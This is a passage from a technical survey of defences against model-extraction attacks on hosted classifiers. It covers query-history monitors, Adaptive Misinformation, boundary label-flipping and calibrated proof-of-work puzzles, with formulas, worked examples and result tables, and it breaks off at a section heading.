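The second monitor measures how much a user has learned about the model from their queries, instead of looking for a style of attack. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) presents it for cloud companies that host other people's models, a service known as machine learning as a service (MLaaS). The company runs the monitor and warns the model's owner when a user seems to have learned too much.

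The owner first chooses a warning threshold and gives the monitor a validation set, a sample of labelled examples. For each user, the monitor trains a decision tree on the queries that the user has sent and the answers that came back. An attacker could have trained the same tree. The monitor then runs the validation set through it and checks how well its leaves separate the classes, using a measure called information gain:

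gain = H(S) − Σ (|Sₗ| / |S|) × H(Sₗ).

H(S) is the entropy of the class labels in the validation set S, and Sₗ is the part of S that falls in leaf l. If every leaf contains only one class, the second term is zero and the gain is at its maximum. The monitor calculates the gain of the owner's tree in the same way. The extraction status is the user's gain as a percentage of the owner's, and the monitor sends a warning when this percentage passes the threshold.

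Suppose the validation set has 50 spam and 50 ordinary emails, so its entropy is one bit. The owner's tree separates them perfectly, for a gain of one bit. The user's tree has two leaves of 50 emails each, one with 40 spam and 10 ordinary emails and the other with 10 spam and 40 ordinary. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the gain is 0.28 bits and the extraction status is 28%.

This user's tree already labels 80 of the 100 emails correctly. A tree that got 92 right, with its errors split evenly, would have a status of only 60%. Status differs from accuracy because someone who has learned nothing can still get half the emails right by guessing at random. An owner who set the threshold at 60%, thinking a copy would then be 60% accurate, would get the warning very late.

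Small validation sets can cause the opposite error. Kesarwani and colleagues used 5% to 10% of each dataset, which is only 21 to 41 examples for their smallest, a survey of 412 people about steak. A leaf that receives a single example has zero entropy, whatever label the tree gives it, so the monitor could overestimate the information gained by a user whose tree has many leaves. The researchers proposed that the owner check the validation set by training a tree on it and measuring how well that tree separates the confidential training data.

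### Measuring how much of the input space a user has covered

Training a tree for every user takes time and requires the monitor to keep every query, so Kesarwani and colleagues also designed a faster method that stores less. For each leaf of the owner's tree, the monitor records only the lowest and highest value of each feature among the user's queries that reached it. These ranges define a box. The leaf is also box-shaped, so it contains the user's whole box, and every input in that box gets the same answer. A user who knows which leaf each query reached can work this out.

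Suppose a leaf covers the values 0 to 10 on two features, and a user has sent the points (2, 3) and (6, 8). The user's box measures 4 by 5 and covers 20% of the leaf. A third query at (9, 9) enlarges it to 7 by 6, or 42%. The monitor adds up the box volumes for each class, divides the sum by that class's total volume, and averages the results, giving more weight to common classes.

Volume can be misleading when there are many features. A user whose queries span 90% of a leaf's width on each of 37 features has covered only 0.9³⁷, or 2%, of its volume. The method also excludes categorical features, such as occupation, because they have no width.

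### How early the warnings came

The tests used four models that Tramèr and colleagues had deployed on BigML. The datasets ranged from the steak survey to a set of 191,283 tax records, which the model used to predict one of 51 US regions. The attackers either sent random queries or used the binary-search attack on decision trees.

The information-gain monitor initially reported a higher status for the binary-search attack than the performance of the attacker's copy justified. Kesarwani and colleagues explain that this attack uses its answers only to recover one leaf at a time, whereas the monitor extracts as much information as it can from all of them. Such an early warning would suit a cautious owner. The status moved closer to the copy's real performance as the queries accumulated. The coverage method tracked that performance more closely throughout, for both attacks.

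Both methods can also combine the histories of several users. The monitor starts with the user who has learned the most, then repeatedly adds the user who contributes the most new information until the group is large enough. Finding a group of five among 10,000 users this way takes about 50,000 comparisons. Checking every possible group would be impractical, since there are about 8 × 10¹⁷.

In one experiment, ten users attacked the same model at once. After each had sent 1,000 queries, the coverage method put the best-informed single user at 28%, the best group of three at 51% and the best group of five at 69%. A 60% warning threshold for single accounts would not have been reached, although five of the accounts together had passed that level.

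However, all ten users in that experiment were attackers. The search finds the group that has learned the most about the model, whether or not its members are working together, so on a real service it might pick out five large customers with no connection to each other. Kesarwani and colleagues report no tests with honest users, alone or in groups, so their monitor's false-positive rate is unknown.

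The choice of attack limits both sets of results. The binary-search attack needs a response that identifies the leaf. According to *TrEEStealer* (2026), which presents a different way to steal decision trees, withholding confidence scores can prevent this attack, so an operator could have stopped it without a monitor. Kesarwani and colleagues also tested random queries, but Quiring and colleagues did not test boundary counting against any attack that works from labels alone.

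### Choosing a threshold and storing the history

Boundary counting measures the share of queries near the boundary, so a customer can send any number of ordinary queries without getting closer to the alarm. Coverage, by contrast, can only grow as an account ages, and information gain will usually grow too, so a loyal customer with varied inputs would eventually pass almost any threshold on these measures. The owner would have to reset them periodically, which a patient attacker could exploit, or accept that the monitor will flag such customers.

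An independent test suggests that it is also hard to set a threshold that catches attackers in time. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to copy a spam filter, a logistic regression with 46 inputs. They sent 47 different queries and repeated each one many times to average out any noise in the answers. With the threshold at 60%, the monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues gave no warning until 36 repetitions, or 1,692 queries. By then the copy agreed with the original on 90% of the test emails.

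Yan and colleagues attribute the delay to converting another kind of model into a decision tree, which loses information. Part of the gap may come from the difference in scale, since a status of 60% corresponds to 92% accuracy in the spam example above. They were also promoting their own monitor, which reached 60% after 17 repetitions, when the copy agreed on 70% of the emails. An owner could lower the threshold to get earlier warnings, but Yan and colleagues caution that an extreme setting would disturb regular users.

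The amount of data stored for each user varies widely by method. For a tree the size of the wine tree, which has 89 leaves and 11 features, boundary counting needs two counts per leaf, or 178 numbers. The coverage method needs 1,958 numbers, however many queries the user sends. The information-gain method has to store the queries themselves, so 10,000 queries require 110,000 values plus the answers.

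A greater obstacle is that boundary counting and coverage both rely on the boxes of a decision tree, and a neural network has no such simple regions. Quiring and colleagues expected their approach to extend to other models whose boundary an attacker tries to locate, and the published 2018 version of *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* includes tests on neural networks. Later detectors mostly avoid the problem by analyzing only the queries, for instance how they are spread out. The three that *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) lists, MMD, PRADA and SEAT, all work this way.

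### From a warning to a response

Quiring and colleagues' monitor gave full service below a threshold and blocked users or returned random answers above it, with no intermediate level. Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor only warned the owner. They noted that an owner could price queries according to the extraction status, which would have turned the monitor into a throttle, but they did not develop or test the idea.

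Yan and colleagues made the response gradual. Their monitor estimates how much a user has learned, called the leakage L, by comparing the user's queries and answers with the training data. The service then adds noise to its answers using differential privacy, where a smaller parameter ε means more noise. As L approaches the owner's limit Lₜ, ε shrinks in proportion to √(Lₜ − L), falling to 71% of its starting value halfway to the limit and to 32% at nine-tenths of the way. The user also has a total allowance of ε, and the service stops answering when it runs out.

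They showed how to combine this with an existing defence for two-class models, which returns some wrong labels for queries close to the decision boundary and leaves other answers unchanged. If ε starts at 1, their formula gives a wrong label to 16% of those queries at first, 21% at half the limit, 30% at nine-tenths and 50% at the limit. The error rate near the boundary depends on the user's history, so an honest user with many borderline cases would get more wrong answers the longer they used the service.

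## Adaptive Misinformation: wrong answers for low-confidence queries

Unlike the monitors in the previous section, Adaptive Misinformation uses the model's confidence and keeps no history. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2020) presents it as a way to protect image classifiers from extraction. If the maximum softmax probability for a query falls below a threshold, the service returns a deliberately wrong answer. This misleads suspicious users instead of slowing them down. Because the service checks each query separately, an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts.

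### How attack queries differ in confidence

Kariyappa and Qureshi assume the attacker has few images of the kind the model was built for and must send substitutes. They tested two attacks from the earlier table of query budgets. In KnockoffNets (listed there as Knockoff), the attacker might send photographs of cats to a classifier of dog breeds. In the Jacobian attack, the attacker repeatedly alters the few relevant images, using the current copy of the model to decide how to change them.

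The researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and recorded its maximum softmax probability on unused test images and on the queries from both attacks. The test images mostly scored high, while the attack queries clustered at lower values. But the test images, which stood in for honest customers' queries, came from the same collection as the training images, so the comparison leaves out customers like a clinic that submits only difficult scans.

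### Training, threshold and switch

The operator first widens the gap in confidence with a technique called outlier exposure. During training, the model sees ordinary labelled examples and also outliers, which are images from some unrelated dataset. The training minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ L(f(x′), U),

where L measures prediction error, x is an ordinary example with label y, x′ is an outlier, U gives every class the same probability and λ sets the weight of the second term. An email sorter trained this way should give about 0.33 to each of its three classes when someone sends it a page of computer code. This training probably hinders copying even without any false answers, because an attacker learns little from near-uniform probabilities.

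The operator also trains a second model, f̂, to give the correct class a low probability. Earlier defences distorted the true answer, which left the distorted version correlated with it. A separate model avoids this. The service then blends the two outputs:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(m − τ))).

Here m is the maximum softmax probability of the true model, τ is the threshold and ν controls how sharply the service switches between the models. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the switch very sharp. With τ at 0.70, misinformation makes up 0.7% of the answer to a query at m = 0.705 and 99.3% at m = 0.695.

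Raising τ gives false answers to more attackers and to more honest users. (The paper says that lowering it has this effect, which contradicts its own formula.)

### How much worse the copies were

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence on handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10 and 17 kinds of flower (Flowers-17). The undefended models were right 99.4%, 91.5%, 93.6% and 98.2% of the time, respectively. The KnockoffNets attacker could make 50,000 queries. The researchers varied τ to plot the service's accuracy against the copy's, and report that the defence cut the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while lowering accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

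The paper gives numbers for only one point on the curve, where the service lost more accuracy. At that point, the service's accuracy on the flower dataset was 91.1%, seven points below the undefended model, and the copy's accuracy was only 14.3%. Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that distorts every answer, left the copy at 63.6% for the same service accuracy. Against the Jacobian attack, Adaptive Misinformation had little or no advantage over Prediction Poisoning when the attacker trained on labels alone.

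Figures for each dataset come from *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021), which compares Adaptive Misinformation with a newer method. The newer method uses an ensemble of five models trained to disagree about outliers, and a secret function of the input decides which model answers. The researchers set Adaptive Misinformation so that the service was about as accurate as it was with the ensemble. The attack was KnockoffNets, again with 50,000 queries.

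| Dataset | Service's accuracy with either defence | Copy, no defence | Copy, Adaptive Misinformation | Copy, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 90.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.0% | 34.8% | 27.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 85.4% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.8% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| Flowers-17 | 95.2% | 69.9% | 27.2% | 30.2% |

The copy of the flower model lost 43 points, but the others lost only two to eight. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, shows why the method can fail. The model misclassifies about a quarter of ordinary images and presumably has low confidence on many more, so a threshold low enough to avoid giving honest users deliberately wrong answers also gives the attacker real answers to many queries. The attacker's images, from CIFAR-10, are also very similar to the model's own. Even the modest reductions may be partly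 due to outlier exposure, which the undefended models did not have.

### Randomising answers near the boundary

Yan and colleagues combined their monitor with boundary differential privacy, a defence for two-class models. The operator chooses a distance Δ, and the service randomly flips some labels for queries within Δ of the decision boundary (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, *BDPL*, 2019).

In logistic regression, the distance from the decision boundary is proportional to |w·x + β|, which also determines the confidence, so a confidence threshold would define the same zone. A neural network has no such formula for the distance, so the service shifts each feature up and down by Δ, runs the model on every shifted input and treats the query as sensitive if any shift changes the label. For one of the test datasets, which has 113 features, this means up to 226 extra runs per query.

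The guarantee is that the answers to any two queries in the zone hardly help an attacker to judge whether their true labels are the same or different:

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr(same true label | answers) / Pr(different true labels | answers) ≤ e^ε.

As in Yan and colleagues' monitor, a smaller ε means more noise. The service flips 46% of the labels in the zone at ε = 0.01, the strictest setting tested, and 22% at ε = 0.64, the loosest. It stores its answers and repeats them for identical queries, so an attacker cannot average out the flips by repeating a query.

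Zheng and colleagues tested the method on census records and on descriptions of mushrooms labelled poisonous or edible, with a logistic regression and a small neural network for each. At ε = 0.01 and the widest zone, the copy's agreement with the original on queries in the zone fell by up to 12%. After 20,000 queries, more than 80% of all answers were correct in every case except the logistic regression on census data.

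An error rate of 20% is high. If the service reaches it by flipping 46% of labels in the low-confidence zone, then 43% of the queries fell in that zone. Attack queries gather near the boundary, so ordinary customers probably got fewer wrong answers overall. But a customer who asked about a mushroom in the zone would still have had a 46% chance of getting the wrong label.

Zheng and colleagues say that no number of queries can reveal the boundary more precisely than the width of the zone. But the guarantee covers only pairs of answers, and the service decides independently for each new input whether to flip the answer. An attacker who sent about 770 slightly different inputs from the same side of the boundary could identify the true label from the majority of the answers with 95% confidence.

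*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) supports this worry with a theorem about linear classifiers. Randomly flipping any fixed share of labels below one half gives essentially no protection as the number of queries n grows, because the copy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n with or without the flips. The theorem covers flips over the whole input space, but averaging should also work inside a zone. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the copies stopped improving within 20,000 queries, so averaging may take many queries when there are more than 100 features.

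### Guessing what attackers will send

Outlier exposure requires the operator to choose outliers without knowing what attackers will use. Kariyappa and Qureshi's test of this was fair to a degree, because their training outliers always differed from the attacker's images. For example, they trained the digit classifier with Japanese characters as outliers and attacked it with Latin letters. For CIFAR-10, however, both the outliers and the attacker's images were everyday photographs.

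A better choice of outliers will not help against an attacker who has suitable data. *MISLEADER* argues that operators can rely less and less on attack queries being out-of-distribution, and that without this signal they have to treat all queries alike. Wang and colleagues tested Adaptive Misinformation on a detector of toxic comments, with an attacker who sent 1,000 to 5,000 sentences. The defence had limited effect, especially when the sentences came from the detector's own domain or the attacker sent many of them. At one cent a query, an attacker could build a copy with 90% of the undefended detector's performance for $10 using sentences from that domain, or for about $50 using sentences from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues were promoting their own defence, which pushes every answer towards the most common class among the user's queries.

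Attackers who have to use synthetic images are easier to detect. *Model-Guardian* (2025) checks batches of 50 queries for signs of such images and wrongly flags at most 2% of ordinary batches, which is still too many for automatic bans. It also returns misleading probabilities, which in separate tests reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model by 19% to 35% across six attacks.

An attacker could also hide substitute images among genuine ones. *D-ADD* (2025), a defence that evaluates a sliding window of queries together, tests this by comparing a copy trained on all the answers with one trained only on the answers to genuine images. The substitutes always improved the copy when there was no defence, but made it worse under *D-ADD*. Adaptive Misinformation evaluates each query alone, so mixing would not change its answer to any of them.

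### Recovering the true answers

An attacker who knows about Adaptive Misinformation could keep only the high-confidence answers, since the true model answers only when it is confident. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that few of the attacker's queries would pass this filter, so the attack would need many more queries. If one query in ten passed, 50,000 usable answers would take 500,000 queries. They add that an operator can sharpen the false probabilities until they look like the true ones, and can blacklist users who send mostly outliers. Blacklisting would again require a history for each user.

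Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) criticise defences of this kind in *ModelGuard*. They argue that because earlier methods choose their distortions by rules of thumb, honest users lose too much accuracy for the protection gained, and an attacker who knows the method can often undo it. Their main defence, ModelGuard-S, groups similar outputs and returns the same stored set of probabilities for the whole group, so an attacker cannot tell which member of the group was the true output. The winning class never changes, and the individual changes in probability add up to no more than a chosen limit, which was 1.0 in the main tests.

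The attacks on Adaptive Misinformation used 50,000 natural images and targeted four models, all trained with outlier exposure. Caltech256 contains photographs of objects in 256 categories, and CUB200 contains photographs of 200 bird species. "Labels only" means that the service returns no probabilities. The copy's accuracy is the highest that any attack achieved, except in the column for attacks without a lookup table.

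| Dataset | Threshold τ | Service's accuracy before and after Adaptive Misinformation | Copy, no defence | Copy, Adaptive Misinformation, without a lookup table | Copy, Adaptive Misinformation, any attack | Copy, labels only | Copy, ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 0.25 | 85.7%, 84.2% | 83.0% | 77.4% | 82.8% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| CUB200 | 0.30 | 82.2%, 81.2% | 71.3% | 52.1% | 71.6% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
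| CIFAR-100 | 0.40 | 75.1%, 74.3% | 66.0% | 64.1% | 65.6% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 93.7%, 92.4% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 87.1% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

The strongest attack seems to cancel the defence completely, but this result probably overstates what an attacker could do. The attack uses a lookup table of possible true outputs and the distorted output that each would produce, and averages the true outputs whose distorted versions match the answer received. To keep the table small, Tang and colleagues filled it only with outputs close to the true one, which a real attacker would not know. Below the threshold, the answer comes almost entirely from the misinformation model and contains almost nothing of the true output, but an average of candidates near the true output would be close to it regardless.

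The defence looks weak even without that attack. It lowered the service's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and the copy's by two to six points on three datasets and 19 on the bird dataset. Withholding the probabilities protected the models about equally well without giving anyone a false label.

Tang and colleagues may have chosen outliers that put Adaptive Misinformation at a disadvantage. For both CIFAR models they used photographs of house numbers, although the attacker sent pictures of everyday things. Kariyappa and Qureshi had used everyday photographs for CIFAR-10. Outliers closer to the attacker's queries might have given better results, but a real operator would also be unsure which to choose.

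An operator could also combine the two measures, giving false answers below the threshold and returning only labels. When attackers in these experiments trained on only the labels from Adaptive Misinformation, their copy of the bird classifier was right 27.3% of the time, compared with 49.1% for a copy trained on true labels. On the other three datasets the difference was only three to five percentage points.

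### False answers for honest users

Honest users whose queries fall below the threshold receive false answers and have no way to know it. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that their method does not suit applications that rely on the confidence of the predictions. Their countermeasure against attackers who filter by confidence, sharpening the false probabilities, makes this problem worse. A clinic could receive a confident wrong diagnosis for scans on which the true model was unsure, when a truthful score of 0.51 would have prompted it to look again.

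The loss in accuracy is also smaller than the share of honest queries that get false answers. Suppose that 3% of honest queries fall below the threshold and that the true model would have answered 40% of them correctly. Giving false answers to all of them lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 points, because the model would have got the rest wrong anyway. As with wrongly flagged accounts, the false answers would go mainly to customers with difficult inputs, who might get them for half their queries.

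These concerns also apply in practice. Official advice on countering distillation includes altering responses, and in June 2026 the undisclosed degradation of a commercial model affected ordinary users.

### A delay on the same trigger

The operator could instead keep the outlier training and the threshold, but answer low-confidence queries truthfully after ten seconds. An honest user flagged by mistake would then wait ten seconds, and could notice the delay and complain. Because mistakes would do less harm, the operator could set a higher threshold. If it caught 5% of honest queries, the average delay for honest users would be half a second per query. At the same threshold, Adaptive Misinformation would give false answers to that 5%.

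The attacker would also still get true answers, so the finished copy would be as good as one made without delays. If 80% of the 50,000 KnockoffNets queries (40,000) fell below the threshold, the delays would total 400,000 seconds, or 4.6 days, for an attacker who sent one query at a time. With 100 accounts, the attack would take about 67 minutes. Adaptive Misinformation would corrupt the same 40,000 answers however many accounts the attacker used. Tang and colleagues similarly object that raising the cost of queries fails when several users pool their answers.

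The two responses also differ in the records they require. In its comparison of defences, *HoneypotNet* (2025) lists the computing puzzles of Dziedzic and colleagues as needing a log of users' queries and altered predictions as needing none. A fixed delay doesn't need a log either, but it needs the cap on parallel requests described earlier.

A fixed delay reveals less about confidence than the earlier example of a delay proportional to entropy, but it can still let an attacker recover probabilities from a service that returns only labels. In logistic regression, an attacker can use labels to find where w·x + β equals zero, but not how quickly the probability changes on either side. An attacker who also knew τ could search for a point where the delay begins, use it to calculate the rate of change, and then calculate the probability for any input.

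## Calibrated proof of work: a puzzle that grows with what a user has learned

A fixed delay does not alter the answers, but it barely slows a user who waits for many at once. A computing puzzle keeps a processor busy during each wait. Dziedzic and colleagues designed a calibrated version in which the service withholds each answer until the user solves a puzzle, and the puzzles get harder as the user's queries reveal more about the model. They wanted ordinary users to spend at most twice as long on their queries, and attackers far longer.

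### Hard to solve, easy to check

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor first proposed puzzles of this kind in 1993, to deter junk email. Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot explain in a blog post about their method that if an email provider makes every sender solve a small puzzle, a person who writes a few messages needs little computing time, but a spammer needs a lot. Similar puzzles protect servers from floods of requests, and Bitcoin mining relies on one called HashCash, which the three researchers adapted.

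HashCash uses a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of bits. The service sends a challenge, and the user searches for a suffix that makes the hash of the challenge followed by the suffix begin with k zeros. Each try succeeds with probability 1 in 2ᵏ, so the search takes 2ᵏ tries on average. The service checks the result with a single hash.

The original program counted zeros in hexadecimal digits, each worth four bits, so each additional zero made the puzzle 16 times harder. Dziedzic and colleagues counted zeros in single bits, so each additional zero doubled the work. On their computers, a puzzle with 20 zero bits took about two seconds, one with 25 took two and a half minutes, and one with 30 took 47 minutes.

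The time needed to solve any one puzzle depends on luck. About one puzzle in 20 takes more than three times the average. Over eight runs, puzzles with 22 zero bits even took longer than those with 23 (24 seconds against 15). An attacker who solves thousands of puzzles can ignore this variation, but an honest user may occasionally wait much longer than the operator intended.

### Teachers that vote on each query

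The service needs to measure how much a query reveals. Counting queries is a poor measure, because an attacker using Knockoff can build about as good a copy from images unlike the model's training data as an ordinary user could from the same number of images similar to it. Dziedzic and colleagues took their measure from PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a method for training models on confidential data.

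The operator splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model, called a teacher, on each. Every teacher then votes on the class of each query. If nearly all of them agree, no single part of the data affected the result much, so the answer reveals little about any one part. If the vote is close, a few training examples could have changed the winner, so PATE assigns the answer a higher privacy loss.

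PATE adds random noise to the vote counts before choosing a winner. The cost depends on the probability that the noise changes the result, which the paper calculates as

q = ½ Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ).

Here n* is the number of votes for the leading class, nᵢ is the number for a rival class i, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The complementary error function, erfc, falls from 1 towards 0 as the lead grows. Each term in the sum is the chance that one rival overtakes the leader. The total slightly overestimates the chance that at least one does, because two rivals can overtake the leader at once.

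Suppose 250 teachers vote on an email, with σ set to 10:

| Votes (spam, promotional, personal) | q |
|---|---|
| 240, 10, 0 | practically 0 |
| 150, 100, 0 | 0.0002 |
| 130, 120, 0 | 0.24 |
| 90, 80, 80 | 0.48 |

The measure responds mainly to near-ties. Even when 100 of the 250 teachers dissent, q is close to zero. The service converts q into a privacy loss under differential privacy and adds it to the user's total, the only number it must store for each user. It uses the votes only to set the puzzle. The original model still gives the answer, so accuracy does not change.

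Teacher disagreement measures how much predictions vary across models, while entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are within one model's output, so one can be high when the other is low. If every teacher scores an email 0.51 for spam and 0.49 for promotional, the vote is unanimous and q is practically zero, although each teacher's probabilities are almost evenly split. When teachers confidently predict different labels, q is high. This is more likely with out-of-distribution inputs, since little in the teachers' different training data would lead them to the same label.

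In the paper's appendix, the total entropy of Knockoff's queries on MNIST was 116 times that of an ordinary user's queries, but the total privacy cost was only 2.1 times as high. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the ratios were 11 and 2.0, and on CIFAR-10 they were about 10 and 1.2. The entropy ratio was larger on all three datasets, but Dziedzic and colleagues state in their slides that privacy cost separates attackers from legitimate users better. The ratios are not enough to show which signal is stronger, because false alarms depend on how much honest users differ from one another, which the experiments did not measure.

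A better argument for the votes is that an attacker needs the training data to calculate the privacy cost, but can calculate entropy from any probabilities the service returns.

The votes add considerably to the operator's computing time. Answering 64 queries took 0.21 seconds on MNIST without the vote-based calculation and 0.46 with it. On SVHN the time rose from 0.25 seconds to 2.17, and on CIFAR-10 from 0.25 to 1.03. Calculating entropy added almost no time. The service also has to run the teachers before it can set the puzzle, so someone who sends queries and never solves the puzzles can still make it do this work. Puzzles originally protected servers from that kind of flood. A small fixed puzzle before the vote would restore some protection.

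Another version needs less computation because it uses only one model. It finds the training examples whose representations in the model are most similar to the query's and takes a vote among their true labels. With this measure, Knockoff's total cost was 9 to 11 times an ordinary user's on the three datasets.

### From excess cost to difficulty

The operator first records the privacy costs of legitimate users and fits a straight line that predicts a user's total cost from the number of queries. When a new batch arrives, the service calculates x, the absolute difference between the user's actual total and the prediction. The time the puzzle should take is

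f(x) = aˣ, with a = 1.0075.

Every additional 93 units of x double this time. A second fitted line converts the time into a number of zero bits.

The paper does not state the units of x or f(x), and its formula does not reproduce its results. On MNIST, Knockoff's total cost exceeded the ordinary user's by 2,725. The formula gives about 700 million for this difference, which is 22 years if the unit is seconds, but the whole attack took under six hours. The experiments presumably rescaled the difference or capped the difficulty.

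Because x is an absolute difference, a user whose queries have a lower total cost than expected also gets harder puzzles. This seems to have happened in the MNIST tests, where the Jacobian attack had a lower total cost than the ordinary user but took slightly longer with the puzzles. An honest customer with unusually clear images could be slowed in the same way.

### How much the puzzles slowed each attack

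Dziedzic and colleagues tested classifiers for MNIST (99.4% accuracy), SVHN (96.2%) and CIFAR-10 (95.6%). They used 250 teachers each for MNIST and SVHN, and 50 for CIFAR-10. Their ordinary user sent randomly chosen in-distribution images that the model had not seen in training. In the table below, slowdown is the time with puzzles divided by the time without them, and the last column shows the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

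| Dataset | User | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Slowdown | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 1.14 | 98.4% |
| MNIST | MixMatch | 8,000 | 58.9 | 67.1 | 1.14 | 99.5% |
| MNIST | Jacobian | 10,000 | 73.6 | 91.1 | 1.24 | 81.4% |
| MNIST | Knockoff | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 289 | 98.7% |
| MNIST | DataFree | 2 million | 14,375 | 276,904 | 19 | 95.2% |
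| SVHN | Ordinary | 24,000 | 833 | 859 | 1.03 | 95.6% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 8,000 | 278 | 286 | 1.03 | 97.2% |
| SVHN | Jacobian | 24,000 | 833 | 6,424 | 7.7 | 26.0% |
| SVHN | Knockoff | 24,000 | 833 | 33,413 | 40 | 92.5% |
| SVHN | DataFree | 2 million | 68,355 | 330,769 | 4.8 | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 1.23 | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 1.24 | 91.7% |
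| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian | 9,000 | 148 | 200 | 1.35 | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 174 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DataFree | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 9.2 | 87.2% |

The ordinary user's queries took 3% to 23% longer, well within the limit of double the time. The Knockoff attack took 40 to 289 times as long. DataFree, which generates its own images, slowed down much less in relative terms, but its attack on CIFAR-10 went from under four days to 34 days.

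The factors for Knockoff are large partly because the unprotected attacks were quick. With the puzzles, copying the CIFAR-10 classifier took 24 hours on the researchers' equipment, which would not deter someone who wanted a valuable model.

The slowdown factors also depend heavily on how the operator sets the curve. In the main results, the puzzles made DataFree on CIFAR-10 about nine times slower. The slides give a factor of 32,000 for what appears to be the same attack, and the appendix, which uses the nearest-neighbour measure, implies 1.6 million. An operator could make the puzzles almost arbitrarily hard for attackers with foreign images, limited by the effect on honest users who differ from the baseline.

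That effect could be severe. In a shorter CIFAR-10 test with 9,000 queries, Knockoff's total cost was only 18% above the ordinary user's, yet the attack took 161 times as long. A clinic whose difficult scans put its total cost 18% above average would presumably wait as long as the attacker. The researchers suggest upper and lower bounds on the expected cost if legitimate users differ substantially, but they tested only one kind of legitimate user, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

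### The attacker with the right images

MixMatch produced the most accurate copy on all three datasets, and on MNIST and SVHN its copies slightly outperformed the originals. The puzzles slowed it by nearly the same factor as the ordinary user, because its queries were also random in-distribution images. Changing the parameter *a* cannot slow one user more than another if their privacy costs grow at the same rate.

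MixMatch needs few answers because it also learns from images without labels. In these tests it had one unlabelled image for each labelled one. It flips and crops each unlabelled image, averages the copy's predictions for these versions, and makes the average more confident to produce a guessed label. It then blends pairs of images and their labels into more training examples. With 100 queries, it built an MNIST copy that was 98.0% accurate, and the queries took less than a second, including the puzzles. With 250 queries, which took under three seconds, it built an SVHN copy that was 90.8% accurate.

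Dziedzic and colleagues reply that an attacker may be unable to collect in-distribution images. This is plausible for private medical records but much less so for photographs of everyday objects. The defence therefore protects a model best when the data it was built for is hard to get.

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined how much this prior knowledge matters by giving attackers different shares of a model's training images and letting them fill the rest of their query budget with foreign data. On CIFAR-10, the foreign queries improved the copy's accuracy by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of them. Without foreign queries, 10% of the training images gave a copy that was 79.2% accurate and 50% gave one that was 92.1% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the original.

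Copies trained on the same images were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed whether the labels were the model's probabilities, its top classes or the true labels. An attacker with suitable images therefore uses the service mainly as a source of labels, and could buy them from human annotators instead.

In another test, Shafran and colleagues gave plausible false answers to queries on which the model had low confidence, much as Adaptive Misinformation does. Attackers who relied on foreign images usually got copies that were about as accurate as if they had never sent those queries, or less accurate. The researchers argue that a defence can stop an attacker who knows exactly which inputs belong to the model's domain only by also making the model worse for its users.

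### Attackers who adapt to the puzzles

Dziedzic and colleagues also designed attacks to minimise the privacy cost. One chose the images with the lowest entropy. On CIFAR-10 with foreign images, this attack saved no time, and its copy reached 70.9% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for ordinary Knockoff. The copy was less accurate because an attacker learns less from images that the model classifies with confidence.

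A stronger attacker knew the exact privacy cost of every image and sent the images with the lowest costs first. This made no difference with in-distribution images, whose privacy costs were all about the same. With foreign images, the strategy worked much better on SVHN, according to the appendix. The attack took 254 seconds, slightly less than the ordinary user's 257, and the copy was right 88.3% of the time. A real attacker would not normally know the exact privacy costs, but this result means that keeping them secret matters more than the paper suggests.

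The researchers argue that attackers learn how much a query adds to their running total only after receiving the answer, too late to decide whether to send it. But the service announces the number of zero bits before the user solves the puzzle, and the researchers' slides list hiding the difficulty as an open problem. An attacker can still infer little about a single query from a single puzzle, because the difficulty depends on the running total and changes in whole bits. Abandoning a hard puzzle does not help either, since the service has already updated the total.

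Padding with ordinary queries does not reduce x, because each raises the actual and expected totals by about the same amount. The researchers tested an attacker who alternated foreign images with a few in-distribution ones. This attacker had a lower privacy cost and a better copy than one who used only foreign images, but did much worse than one who used only in-distribution images.

### Fast and slow processors

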